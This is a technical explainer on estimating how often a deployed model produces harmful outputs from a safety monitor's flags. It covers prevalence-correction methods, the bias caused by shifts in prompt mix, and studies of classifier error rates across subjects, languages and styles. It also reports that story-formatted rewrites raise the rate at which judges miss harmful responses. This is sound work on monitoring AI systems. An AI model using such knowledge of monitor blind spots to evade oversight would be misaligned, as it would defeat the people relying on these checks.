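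Analysts can recalibrate the scores on labelled data before running the procedure, and neural networks often need this. Alexandari and colleagues found that temperature scaling, a popular method that makes all of a network's probabilities more or less extreme by a single factor, left systematic errors in the average probability. Methods that also include an adjustable offset for each class gave better estimates. With two classes, the simplest of these is Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve with a slope and an offset. Alexandari and colleagues also recommend setting π₀ to the average calibrated probability in the labelled set, instead of the actual share of harmful labels. Then, when nothing has changed, any remaining error in the average cancels and the procedure returns its starting value. With these precautions, expectation-maximisation did better than the adjusted-count methods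 on image collections and on scans for diabetic eye disease.

The labelled examples must still represent each class properly. Saerens and colleagues assume that whoever built the labelled set chose examples by class and not by their other features. A developer who collects harmful examples by reviewing high-scoring outputs breaks this assumption, because harmful outputs with low scores never enter the set.

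### The linear-equation family

A simpler group of methods reduces each output to one number and compares averages. Tasche (2024), in *Comments on Friedman's Method for Class Distribution Estimation*, gives the general form. Let Z be any quantity computed from an output's score. Under prior shift,

average Z in the traffic = π × (average Z among harmful outputs) + (1 − π) × (average Z among harmless outputs).

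Solving for π gives

π = (traffic average − harmless average) / (harmful average − harmless average).

The formula uses the average of Z in each class, taken from the labelled set, and the average of Z over the traffic. The two class averages must differ. If Z is 1 for a flagged output and 0 otherwise, the formula is the adjusted count. If Z is the monitor's probability of harm, the formula is the probabilistic adjusted count, which uses every score. The probabilities don't need to be calibrated, because we measure the average probability in each class from the labelled set.

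**Friedman's method** chooses Z to make the denominator as large as possible. It flags an output when the output's calibrated probability of harm is higher than the harmful share of the labelled set, which is the same as flagging every score that is more common among harmful outputs than among harmless ones. The flags then go into the adjusted count. If a higher score always means a higher probability of harm, the method is equivalent to using the threshold with the largest J, which Forman had proposed earlier.

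Tasche points out that Friedman's method maximises the denominator, J, and does not directly minimise the variance. This matters when harm is rare. In the three-band example, two bands are much more common among harmful outputs than among harmless ones, so Friedman's method flags both, and J is 0.83. Flagging only the top band would lower J to 0.50 but remove 95% of the false alarms. With known error rates, the standard error in an audit of 100,000 outputs would fall from 0.027 to 0.019 percentage points, almost as low as with the full distribution.

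Tasche also compared the variances in a case with two overlapping bell curves, assuming unlimited labelled data. Maximum likelihood had the lowest variance at every prevalence, as theory requires. A method equivalent to the probabilistic adjusted count nearly matched it when the prevalence was close to that of the labelled set, but did badly when the two were far apart. Friedman's method was less sensitive to this difference. Yet Tasche notes that on many real datasets Friedman's method seems to have done better than expectation-maximisation. A plausible reason is that errors in the probabilities affect Friedman's method less, because it uses only which side of a cut-off each output falls on, while maximum likelihood uses the exact value of every probability.

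**Black-box shift estimation** extends the adjusted count to any number of classes, so an operator can estimate separate rates for, say, harmless outputs, help with cyberattacks and encouragement of self-harm. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes the method. The operator first uses the labelled set to estimate a confusion matrix, a table showing how often the classifier assigns each label to outputs of each true class. The operator then counts how often the classifier assigns each label in the traffic and solves the resulting system of linear equations for the true shares. With two classes, this gives the adjusted count.

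The method assumes prior shift, at least some labelled examples of every class that occurs in the traffic, and a confusion matrix that can be inverted (for two classes, this means that J is not zero). It works even if the classifier is biased or badly calibrated. Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimates converge on the true shares as the data grow, and they give a bound on the error. The bound depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the confusion matrix, which for a perfect classifier is the share of the rarest class in the labelled set. With a perfect classifier, their guarantee begins at about 2,500 labels if the labelled set is balanced, but at nearly 800 million if it is a random sample at a prevalence of 0.145%. Bounds like this are very loose, but they correctly suggest that, for these methods, harmful examples should make up a much larger share of the labelled set than of the traffic.

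### Fisher consistency

Some plausible methods give the wrong answer even with unlimited data. Tasche (2017), in *Fisher Consistency for Prior Probability Shift*, proposes a minimum standard that rules them out. An estimator is Fisher consistent under prior shift if it returns the true prevalence whenever it is applied to the complete distributions instead of samples. A method that meets this standard can still be very noisy.

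The adjusted count meets the standard because, under prior shift, its formula is the mixture equation solved for π. Tasche proves that expectation-maximisation meets it too. CDE-Iterate, a method from Xue and Weiss (2009), does not. It works like expectation-maximisation, but its new prevalence estimate is the share of outputs whose probability is above one half, rather than the average probability. It then updates the probabilities and repeats the calculation.

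Tasche tested the methods on two bell curves two standard deviations apart. The training data were half positive, and the table gives the estimates when the true share in the test data was 1%:

| Method | Complete distributions | One sample of 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adjusted count | 1.00% | −0.10% |
| Expectation-maximisation | 1.00% | 0.70% |
| CDE-Iterate, first pass | 16.55% | 16.37% |
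| CDE-Iterate, second pass | 4.06% | 4.02% |
| CDE-Iterate, converged | 0% | 0% |

The second column comes from a single draw, so it is weak evidence about which of the two consistent methods is less noisy. It does show how far off a consistent method can be at a prevalence of 1%, even with 10,000 labelled examples and 10,000 test cases.

In the running example, CDE-Iterate would return the flag rate. Starting from a balanced labelled set, it counts every flagged output and gets 0.51%. At that prevalence, a flagged output has a 52% chance of being harmful, which is still above one half, so the method counts the same outputs again and stops.

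An estimator is Fisher consistent only for a particular kind of change. Tasche also tested a case in which both class distributions changed shape but their ratio at each score stayed the same. With a true share of 1%, expectation-maximisation still gave exactly 1%, because it uses only this ratio, while the adjusted count gave 0.80%. He then changed the ratio too, making each score weaker evidence than in the training data. With the true share still 1%, expectation-maximisation gave 13.1% and the adjusted count gave 15.8%, even with the complete distributions. Using the whole score distribution therefore doesn't correct for a change in how strongly each score indicates harm.

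### The upper tail of the harmless scores

When harm is rare, nearly all the information about prevalence comes from the highest scores. In the three-band example, the top band contains only 925 outputs in a million but provides about 91% of the full distribution's information about π. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how many harmless outputs score that high. If the operator believed that 0.04% of harmless outputs scored in the top band, instead of 0.02%, the band would give an estimate of 0.105% for π. If the operator believed that none did, the estimate would be 0.185%.

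Because almost all outputs are harmless, unlabelled traffic is enough to estimate the bulk of the harmless score distribution very accurately. But most outputs in the top score band are harmful, so estimating how many there are harmless requires labels.

Those labels are hard to get. If the operator reviews 1,000 randomly chosen harmless outputs, there is an 82% chance that none of them falls in the top band. Maximum likelihood would then treat every output in that band as certainly harmful. If one does fall there, the operator would estimate that 0.1% of harmless outputs fall in the band. That is more than the band's share of all traffic, so the band alone would give a negative estimate of the harmful share.

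The top band still gives a better estimate than the flag rate. With 1,000 labelled harmless outputs, uncertainty about the harmless share contributes a standard error of about 0.09 percentage points if the operator uses only the top band, compared with 0.24 if it uses all flags. To reduce that standard error to a tenth of the prevalence, the operator would need about 38,000 labelled harmless outputs with the top band and about 270,000 with all flags.

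High-scoring harmless outputs also differ from typical harmless traffic. In the running example, about three-quarters of the false flags come from security questions, so the high-scoring part of the estimated harmless distribution, which matters most, depends on how many security questions happened to be in the labelled set.

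## When ignoring the prompt type biases the estimate

A monitor whose error rates differ between prompt types biases the pooled estimate only if the proportions of those types also differ between the labelled set and the traffic, among either the harmful outputs or the harmless ones. When harm is rare, the harmless outputs cause nearly all of the error.

### What a pooled score distribution is made of

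Write aₖ for the share of all harmful outputs that belong to prompt type k, and bₖ for the share of all harmless outputs that do. Write h₁ₖ(s) and h₀ₖ(s) for the score distributions of harmful and harmless outputs within that type. The pooled distributions are then

h₁(s) = Σ aₖ h₁ₖ(s) and h₀(s) = Σ bₖ h₀ₖ(s),

where the sums run over the prompt types. The pooled error rates are averages with the same weights, aₖ for r and bₖ for f. In the running example, the weights are:

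| | Ordinary chat | Security questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all traffic | 90% | 10% |
| Share of harmful outputs (aₖ) | 31% | 69% |
| Share of harmless outputs (bₖ) | 90.1% | 9.9% |

Almost all outputs are harmless, so the harmless row is almost the same as the traffic row. This means it changes when users ask different things but hardly changes when the model becomes more or less harmful. The harmful row depends on both the traffic and the harm rates. If a safeguard cut the harm rate on security questions from 1% to 0.05%, the rate for ordinary chat, security questions would fall from 69% of harmful outputs to 10% with no change in traffic.

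Wu and Resnick apply the same decomposition to individual inputs. Their classifier always gives the same input the same score, so the distribution of scores within a class can change only if the mix of inputs in that class changes.

Class labels often don't show the mix of types within each class. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, give the example of ecologists who count plankton from photographs and group many species into a few broad classes. When a broad class becomes more common, it is often because a single species has become more common, which also changes the typical appearance of the class. If the ecologists counted species instead, only the species' shares would have changed.

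The weights also have to match the unit of measurement. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. An item with a million views counts a million times in that share, so the labelling model's error rates have to be weighted by views too. If the model makes more mistakes on widely seen content, a validation set that counts each item once gives the wrong rates, even if it includes every kind of content.

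### The bias formula

Suppose the operator measured r_lab and f_lab on the labelled set, while the pooled rates in the current traffic are r_now and f_now. The current flag rate is

p = π r_now + (1 − π) f_now,

but the operator computes (p − f_lab) / (r_lab − f_lab). Subtracting the true prevalence π, and collecting terms, leaves

bias = [π (r_now − r_lab) + (1 − π)(f_now − f_lab)] / (r_lab − f_lab).

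With unlimited data, sampling error disappears and only this bias remains. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) proves the same result for a language-model judge that grades the work of AI agents, where the judge's error rates depend on what an agent did and different agents do different things. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) derives it for an evaluator who measures a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reuses those rates for another model.

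Fiedler also checked the formula on real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered mathematics questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and Mistral Large judged their reasoning. Gemma's true accuracy was 73.8%. When Fiedler corrected Gemma's score using the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers, the estimate was 7.3 points too low. The formula accounts for 5.4 of those points, and Fiedler attributes the other 1.9 to sampling noise in the error rates.

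In that test, the true-positive term was larger than the false-positive term because most of the answers were correct. It contributed about −8.4 points, and the false-positive term offset about 3 of them. When harm is rare, the false-positive term is larger because, as shown earlier, the estimate is then far more sensitive to f than to r.

With only two prompt types, the drift in the false-positive rate is the gap between the two types' false-positive rates, 0.03 − 0.001, times the difference between traffic and the labelled set in the share of harmless outputs that come from security prompts. Dividing this drift by J, which is 0.83, gives the shift in the estimate. Each percentage point of difference in that share therefore shifts the estimate by about 0.035 percentage points, or nearly a quarter of the true prevalence.

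A mismatch among harmful outputs biases the estimate far less than one among harmless outputs. If every labelled harmful output came from ordinary chat, when 69% should have come from security questions, and the labelled harmless outputs were a fair sample, the estimate would be 0.134% instead of 0.145%. Getting the harmless mix wrong by a third of one percentage point would cause about as much bias. So an operator who struggles to find harmful examples can take them from whichever prompt types supply them without adding much of this bias, provided that the harmless examples match the traffic's mix of prompt types.

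Ameur and colleagues also write the drift in each error rate as a covariance across the labelled outputs of one class. The two quantities that vary are the monitor's error rate on each type and the ratio of that type's share of the class in the traffic to its share of the class in the labelled set. A very good monitor can therefore cause a large bias if its few mistakes fall on types whose share has grown, while a poor monitor causes none if its error rates are the same for every type.

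#### Methods that use the whole score distribution

Fitting the whole score distribution doesn't avoid the problem, because the pooled distributions drift in the same way as the pooled rates. For any method that compares averages of some score-based quantity Z, the formula still holds if we replace r with Z's average among harmful outputs and f with its average among harmless outputs.

The bias can be much smaller, though, if the estimate uses only the highest scores. In the three-band example from the previous section, half of harmful outputs but only 0.02% of harmless ones reached the top band. Suppose that half is the same for both prompt types, and that harmless security questions are again thirty times as likely as harmless chat to score that high. If security questions then doubled to 20% of traffic, the top band alone would give an estimate of 0.270% when the true rate was 0.240%,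 while using all the flags would give 0.583%. The top band does better because so few harmless outputs reach it that even a thirtyfold difference between prompt types is small in absolute terms. If false alarms on security questions tended to get the highest scores, that advantage would shrink or disappear.

### When there is no bias

The bias is zero exactly when the numerator of the formula is zero, which can happen in four ways.

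**The labelled set is a random sample of the same traffic.** In the running example, ignoring the prompt type gave the right answer in this case. Edwards, Cole and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Differential Outcome Misclassification Matter for Estimating Prevalence?*, confirmed this in simulations of health surveys. They generated data in five ways and compared an estimator that assumed one set of error rates with one that let the rates vary with a characteristic of the participants. The estimator with one set of rates had little bias when that characteristic had the same distribution in the validation data as in the target population, and was biased otherwise. The labelled set must also come from the same period as the traffic, so a random sample of March's traffic doesn't qualify for an April estimate.

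**If the monitor behaves the same way on every prompt type**, ignoring the type doesn't bias the estimate, because averaging equal numbers gives the same result whatever the mix of types. For the adjusted count, only r and f have to be equal across types, but for a method that uses the whole score distribution, the whole distribution has to match.

**The mix of types within each class is unchanged.** The labelled set can then have a far higher share of harmful outputs than the traffic without biasing the estimate, as long as its builders sampled at random within each class. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this with a language-model judge, varying only the share of positives in the labelled set and keeping the test set at about 51% positive. The adjusted count's average bias stayed below 0.7 percentage points. The paper's own method, which learns a calibration curve, was off by 14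 points when the labelled set was 30% or 70% positive.

If the traffic has changed since labelling, the mix of prompt types stays the same in both classes only if the odds of harm have changed by the same factor in every prompt type and the traffic shares have barely moved. A safeguard that halves the harm rate in every prompt type comes very close to meeting this condition, which is why the adjusted count in the earlier example was only slightly off (0.074% against a true 0.0725%).

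A safeguard that works on only one type of prompt violates the condition, but the resulting bias is still small when harm is rare. If the harm rate on security questions fell from 1% to 0.05%, the true prevalence would be 0.05%, and the estimate using the old error rates would be 0.057%. The pooled correction therefore stays fairly accurate when the model's behavior changes, but not when people change what they ask.

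**The errors cancel.** An overestimate from one term can offset an underestimate from the other. This is unlikely in the running example because the true-positive term is too small to offset much. For the errors to cancel, security questions would have to make up between 9.6% and 10.1% of the labelled harmless outputs, close to the correct share of 9.9%, whatever the mix of harmful examples.

Errors cancel more easily when positives are common. On engineering questions, Fiedler found that one judge's raw scores gave exactly the right gap between the two models, 1.2 points. The judge had underestimated both models by about the same amount, and Fiedler calls the result accurate "only by luck". An evaluator who saw only the comparison could have taken it as evidence that the judge was reliable.

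### Three labelled sets that give the wrong answer

The table applies the formula to three labelled sets, each large enough that sampling error doesn't matter. The last two columns split the bias into its two terms, in percentage points.

| Labelled set | r_lab | f_lab | True prevalence | Estimate | True-positive term | False-positive term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half of each class from each type | 0.850 | 0.0155 | 0.145% | −1.25% | −0.003 | −1.391 |
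| Ordinary chat only | 0.900 | 0.001 | 0.145% | 0.453% | −0.011 | +0.319 |
| Random sample of last month's traffic, before security questions doubled | 0.831 | 0.003875 | 0.240% | 0.583% | −0.004 | +0.347 |

#### Equal numbers from each type

A team that wants to test its monitor thoroughly might well collect 500 harmful and 500 harmless outputs of each type. That is a sensible way to find out how the monitor does on security questions. Pooling the results is the mistake. Half of the labelled harmless outputs are then security questions, compared with a tenth in the traffic, so the measured false-positive rate is four times too high:

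(0.005075 − 0.0155) / (0.85 − 0.0155) = −0.0125, or −1.25%.

The raw flag rate was too high by 0.36 points, and the "corrected" figure is too low by 1.39.

With these error rates, the monitor would flag 1.55% of outputs even if none were harmful, but it flags only 0.51%. Edwards and colleagues call such a combination incompatible. Clipping the negative estimate to zero would hide evidence that the error rates come from the wrong traffic.

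#### Ordinary chat only

A labelled set might contain only ordinary chat because the team took it from a public collection of conversations, or gathered it before security professionals started using the product. Using such a set makes the estimate about three times too high. At the set's false-positive rate of 0.1%, the correction removes about 1,000 false flags per million outputs. There are actually 3,870, so the other 2,871 are counted as harmful outputs.

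#### Last month's error rates

Last month, the operator correctly measured r = 0.831 and f = 0.003875 on a large random sample, and the resulting estimate was exactly 0.145%. Security questions then grew from 10% to 20% of traffic. The harm rate and the monitor's behaviour stayed the same within each prompt type, so only the mix of prompts changed.

The true prevalence rises, because security questions more often get harmful answers:

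0.8 × 0.0005 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0024, or 0.240%.

The flag rate rises too, from 0.507% to 0.870%:

0.8 × 0.00145 + 0.2 × 0.0377 = 0.0087.

Correcting the new flag rate with last month's error rates gives

(0.0087 − 0.003875) / (0.831 − 0.003875) = 0.00583, or 0.583%.

The current pooled rates are r_now = 0.817 and f_now = 0.00676. Putting them into the bias formula gives these two terms:

- true-positive term: 0.0024 × (0.8167 − 0.8310) / 0.8272 = −0.00004, or −0.004 points;
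- false-positive term: 0.9976 × (0.006756 − 0.003875) / 0.8272 = 0.00347, or +0.347 points.

Together they account for the whole gap of 0.343 points between 0.240% and 0.583%. The false-positive rate has risen by only 0.29 percentage points, which few people would notice in a report on the monitor's accuracy, but that rise is larger than the prevalence the operator is trying to measure.

#### The size of the error in experiments

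Ameur and colleagues simulated four agents whose work differed in ways that affected the judge's error rates, and gave the correction perfectly accurate calibration rates. The estimated success rate was still off by up to 24.5 percentage points. The 95% intervals contained the true rate 1.6% of the time, and the corrected scores never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 repetitions. Ameur and colleagues call the benchmark semi-synthetic and say the method still needs tests with live judges on real agents. The results show how large the error can get but don't measure its typical size.

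González and colleagues used real text, Amazon reviews of books and electronics, to estimate the share of reviews that were positive. They varied the proportion of book reviews separately in the labelled set and in the test samples. The table gives the average absolute error, in percentage points, when half of the reviews were positive in both:

| Method | Same mix | Book share differs by 50 points | Labels all from one category, test all from the other |
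| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw count | 1.4 | 1.9–2.1 | 7.0–10.7 |
| Adjusted count | 1.8 | 2.5–2.9 | 9.0–14.7 |
| Histogram matching | 1.7 | 2.8–3.0 | 14.2–15.5 |
| Expectation-maximisation | 1.5 | 2.3–3.0 | 11.5–20.0 |

(Each range covers the two directions of the shift.)

A moderate change in the mix of categories added little error here. A complete change added a lot, and more to the methods that use the whole score distribution than to the adjusted count. The raw count had the smallest error throughout, but the comparison favoured it because the true share of positives hadn't changed, so the other methods had nothing to correct. González and colleagues also trained a new classifier on each labelled set, so some of the error comes from classifiers trained without one of the categories. A fixed monitor would not add that error. But an error of even one percentage point, which is trivial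 when half of the reviews are positive, would be seven times the true prevalence in the running example.

González and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they changed only one subgroup, by adding or removing positive book reviews. Methods that assume each class's score distribution stays constant became less accurate, and the researchers conclude that the adjustment can become "detrimental". The raw count became more accurate because two of its errors happened to offset each other.

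### Why the bias can look like a trend

A developer who tracks prevalence from month to month usually measures the monitor's error rates once and keeps using them. With the running example's rates, measured when security questions made up 10% of traffic, the estimate depends on their current share as follows:

| Security questions, share of traffic | True prevalence | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
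| 5% | 0.098% | −0.074% |
| 9% | 0.136% | 0.101% |
| 10% | 0.145% | 0.145% |
| 11% | 0.155% | 0.189% |
| 20% | 0.240% | 0.583% |

The model is the same in every row. For each percentage point of traffic that moves to security questions, the true prevalence rises by about 0.01 points and the estimate by about 0.044. The estimate therefore always moves in the right direction, but more than four times as far as it should. It reaches zero when security questions fall to about 6.7% of traffic, even though the model still produces harmful outputs. An ordinary fluctuation in their share between 9% and 11%, perhaps between weekends and working days, would make the estimate nearly double and then fall back.

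Wu and Resnick warn that assuming stable class distributions amplifies any change in a classifier's output and can push estimates to 0 or 100%. Dividing by J also magnifies changes in the flag rate that are unrelated to harm, so a weak monitor, which has a small J, would exaggerate the false part of the trend more.

Even the true rise in prevalence, from 0.145% to 0.240%, comes entirely from users asking more questions of the risky type. The model answers each type of question exactly as harmfully as before. The rise matters to someone who wants to know how much harm the deployment produces, but it doesn't show whether the latest version of the model is worse.

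The bias can also hide a real improvement. Suppose a new safeguard halves the harm rate in both prompt types in the same month that security questions double. The true prevalence falls from 0.145% to 0.120%, but the estimate more than triples, to 0.468%, and the developer might withdraw a safeguard that works. Ameur and colleagues, writing about ranking agents, state that two estimates come out in the wrong order exactly when the difference between their biases is larger than the true difference and has the opposite sign.

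Fiedler found a reversal of this kind on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but when the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers were applied to both models, the estimate put Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). In the labelled data, the judge had accepted about 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, so the correction counted many of Gemma's correct answers as wrong.

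Dobi and colleagues report that, at Pinterest, the quality of labelling decisions and shifts in the mix of topics often drive day-to-day changes in measured prevalence more than sampling error does. When measured prevalence rises suddenly, they label the same sample again and send the most influential positives to experts before accepting that the rise is real.

A check like that would work in the running example. If prevalence had really reached 0.583% with unchanged error rates, about 56% of flagged outputs would be harmful. The true figure after the shift is about 23%, almost the same as the month before. Reviewing a hundred random flags would distinguish 56% from 23%.

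### Why more traffic doesn't help

The bias formula does not include sample size, so running the monitor on more outputs narrows the interval around the wrong value. After the shift to 20% security questions, a sample of 10,000 outputs would give a 95% interval of roughly 0.36% to 0.80%, and a million outputs would give roughly 0.56% to 0.61%. Both intervals miss the true rate of 0.240%, but the narrower one looks much more trustworthy. The usual interval formulas account for sampling error in p, r and f, but they assume that r and f are the right quantities to estimate.

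Richer methods have the same limit. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (2022) studies classifiers corrected for prior shift when the real change was in the shares of hidden subgroups. The corrected predictions differ from the best possible ones even when the complete distributions are known, so the error comes from assuming prior shift rather than from a shortage of data.

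More labels don't help either if they come from the same wrong mix. Ten times as many examples, half from each type, would give a very precise false-positive rate of 0.0155, but the estimated rate of harmful outputs would still be −1.25%. A smaller labelled set with the right mix would give a better estimate, and so would separate error rates for each type. *Are we validly assessing major depression disorder risk and associated factors* describes earlier work on a questionnaire that screened mothers for depression before or after birth. In that work, ignoring the difference in error rates between the two periods biased the estimated prevalence considerably, while using separate rates left almost no bias.

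Ameur and colleagues consider spending more computing power on each judgment by running the judge several times and taking a majority vote, which may or may not help. If the runs are independent, voting makes the judge more accurate on items where it is usually right and less accurate on items where it is usually wrong. In the running example, suppose each harmless security question has the same 3% chance of a false alarm on every run. A vote of three would cut the false-positive rate to 0.26% and remove most of the bias. But if the false alarms all come from 5% of those questions, each of which the monitor flags 60% of the time, voting would raise the rate from 3% to 3.24%. The second pattern seems at least as plausible, since a harmless question full of malware vocabulary looks equally alarming on every run.

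## How far monitor errors differ between prompt types

Published false-positive rates for safety classifiers range from under 0.1% to over 60%, depending on which harmless prompts or responses the testers chose. Even the smaller differences matter to an operator measuring a prevalence of 0.1%.

Three tests of Llama Guard 3 8B, a safety classifier from Meta, show how much a single monitor's false-positive rate can vary. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) ran it on five collections of ordinary material, such as mathematics problems and general instructions, and it flagged an average of 0.07% of responses. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 50 harmless responses from a safety benchmark, and it flagged 12%. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 6,998 pairs of prompts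 and responses, of which 3.56% were harmful. It flagged 44.6% of the harmful pairs with a precision of 17.4%, which implies a false-positive rate of about 7.8%.

More than half of the prompts in that last test are labeled malicious, and a classifier can easily mistake a safe answer to a malicious prompt for a harmful one. But the three tests also define harm differently, so the choice of prompts may not explain the whole gap.

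### Subject matter

Specialist subjects often cause more false alarms than ordinary ones. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a smaller version of Llama Guard flagged 6.4% of harmless clinical questions, while Google's ShieldGemma flagged 1.3%. Both caught more than 98% of the harmful questions. OpenAI's moderation service almost never flagged a harmless clinical question but caught only 46% of the harmful ones. An operator who assumed it caught 90% of them would report about half the true prevalence.

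The subject with the most false positives can depend on the model used with the monitor. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) tested a detector called LADE with six open models, on 750 harmless security questions, 1,000 medical ones and 1,063 legal ones. With Qwen3-8B, LADE flagged 12.1% of the security questions, 4.5% of the medical ones and 0.5% of the legal ones. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it flagged none of the security questions and 3.9% of the medical ones. So an operator can't safely assume that a detector's error rates with one model will hold with another.

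Ordinary prompts can also be difficult to classify. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that its detector, HERALD, had an average false-positive rate of 1.2% over seven kinds of harmless prompt on a Llama model. HERALD flagged none of the mathematics or coding prompts, but it flagged 5.3% of those in Alpaca, a collection of general instructions.

The table shows the bias formula's results for some of these rates. We assume that 0.1% of outputs are truly harmful and that the monitor catches 90% of harmful outputs of every kind. We also assume that the operator has measured the false-positive rate only on the first kind of harmless material, but that a tenth of the harmless traffic is of the second kind.

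| Monitor | First kind (false-positive rate) | Second kind (false-positive rate) | Estimate when the truth is 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LADE with Qwen3-8B | Legal (0.47%) | Security (12.13%) | 1.40% |
| LADE with Qwen3-8B | Security (12.13%) | Medical (4.50%) | −0.88% |
| LADE with Llama-3-8B | Security (0%) | Medical (3.90%) | 0.53% |
| HERALD with Llama-8B | Mathematics (0%) | General instructions (5.3%) | 0.69% |
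| Llama Guard 3 8B | Ordinary material (0.07%) | Mishra and colleagues' pairs (7.8%) | 0.96% |

Every estimate is either negative or more than five times too high. If only 1% of the harmless traffic were of the second kind, the errors would be a tenth as large, and the estimate in the first row would still be more than double the truth. (LADE and HERALD were tested on prompts, and a monitor that also reads the responses could have smaller or larger gaps.)

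Google tests its probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on prompts that differ in subject and length. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes separate test sets for short harmless prompts, harmless security questions that resemble attacks, and long prompts built from coding traffic, which average more than 900,000 tokens. To save computation, Google trained the probes without long prompts, so an error rate measured on short prompts may not apply to long ones.

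### Language

The largest gaps are between languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that the larger version of its classifier flagged 60.7% of harmless prompts in Indic languages and 52.6% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with an average of 19.2% across language groups. If harmless prompts in Indic languages made up 1% of a deployment's traffic and 0.1% of all outputs were harmful, false flags on those prompts would equal 0.6% of all outputs, six times the number of harmful ones.

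HaloGuard's developers blame a shortage of safety training data in those languages, which makes the classifier more likely to label text "unsafe" at its current threshold. A higher threshold might fix much of the problem, but checking this would require error rates at more than one threshold.

*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) found far smaller differences when it translated the same inputs for classifiers that watch AI agents. Across five small general-purpose models, translation into Swahili and Amharic raised the false-positive rate by 0.9 percentage points (interval 0.3 to 1.4) and lowered the true-positive rate by about the same amount. Still, if a tenth of the traffic moved to those languages, the estimate would rise by about 0.1 points, which would double it at a prevalence of 0.1%. Because the translated inputs had the same content, these figures measure only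 the effect of language. Real users who speak different languages may also ask about different things.

Vocabulary also changes within a language. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges on 194 English prompts that used slang or mentioned events from after July 2024. Explaining the new terms raised the judges' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.06. Explaining regional terms didn't consistently help on 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, perhaps because the judges already knew those terms. So a monitor may get worse over time as its users adopt new words, even if they keep asking about the same subjects. But F1 doesn't separate misses from false alarms, so these results don't show how far a prevalence estimate would move.

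### Style

Eiras and colleagues tested whether style alone changes a judge's errors. They took 100 responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bullet list, a news report and a story. A human labeller who saw only the rewritten versions agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time. Bullet lists made little difference, but stories changed the error rates of all four judges:

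| Judge | Harmful responses missed, original → story | Harmless responses flagged, original → story |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% |

The drop in HarmBench's false alarms affects a prevalence estimate much more than the larger change that the paper emphasises, a 24-point rise in the share of harmful responses missed. If an operator used HarmBench's original error rates on stories at a prevalence of 0.1%, the extra misses would lower the estimate by 0.04 percentage points, and the drop in false alarms would lower it by about 12. The size of the false-alarm effect is very uncertain because it comes from only four responses, with 50 in each class.

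For three of the judges, misses rose while false alarms fell. This would happen if the story format lowered the scores of harmful and harmless responses alike, in which case a lower threshold would catch some of the harmful responses that were missed.

### Ranking, calibration and thresholds

Researchers usually measure a monitor's ranking by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5. If every score rises by the same amount, AUROC stays the same, but more harmless items pass the threshold. The adjusted count and histogram matching would then give wrong estimates with old labels, and new labels would correct them. Expectation-maximisation has the further weakness of needing calibrated probabilities. If the ranking gets worse, new labels can still remove the bias, but every method's estimates become noisier.

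Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found clear cases in which updating a model made a probe's threshold inaccurate without making the probe much worse at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and replaced the underlying model with an updated version without changing the probe or the prompts. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one, but AUROC never fell by more than 0.006.

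In the worst case, the update turned the base version of Mistral-7B into a chat model. The false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, and the true-positive rate also rose, from about 40% to 79%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the adjusted count with the old error rates would give an estimate of about 37%. In the second of the study's two phases, eight of the nine comparisons updated a model that was already tuned for chat, which is closer to what a developer of a deployed product would do. Only two of those eight crossed the doubling or halving limit. (That phase also used a different input format, so the kind of update may not explain the improvement.)

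In all nine comparisons of the first phase, rescoring the stored harmless prompts with the new model and resetting the threshold brought the false-positive rate back to 1%. This needed no new labels because the prompts hadn't changed. A monitor of outputs would be harder to repair because an updated model writes new responses, which the old labels don't apply to.

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, measured all three kinds of failure for a single score. They trained a classifier on attention patterns inside Llama-3.1-8B to recognise harmful prompts, and held out 774 harmless and 2,671 harmful prompts for testing. They then changed the wording or language of the test prompts, and also tested the classifier on a different collection of prompts. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability that a prompt is harmful and the observed share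 of harmful prompts.

| Test prompts | AUROC | Calibration error | F1, old threshold | F1, new threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.985 | 0.045 | 0.925 | 0.937 |
| English, after a round trip through translation | 0.987 | 0.041 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Paraphrased | 0.858 | 0.203 | 0.734 | 0.769 |
| Chinese | 0.802 | 0.247 | 0.731 | 0.719 |
| French | 0.778 | 0.232 | 0.688 | 0.749 |
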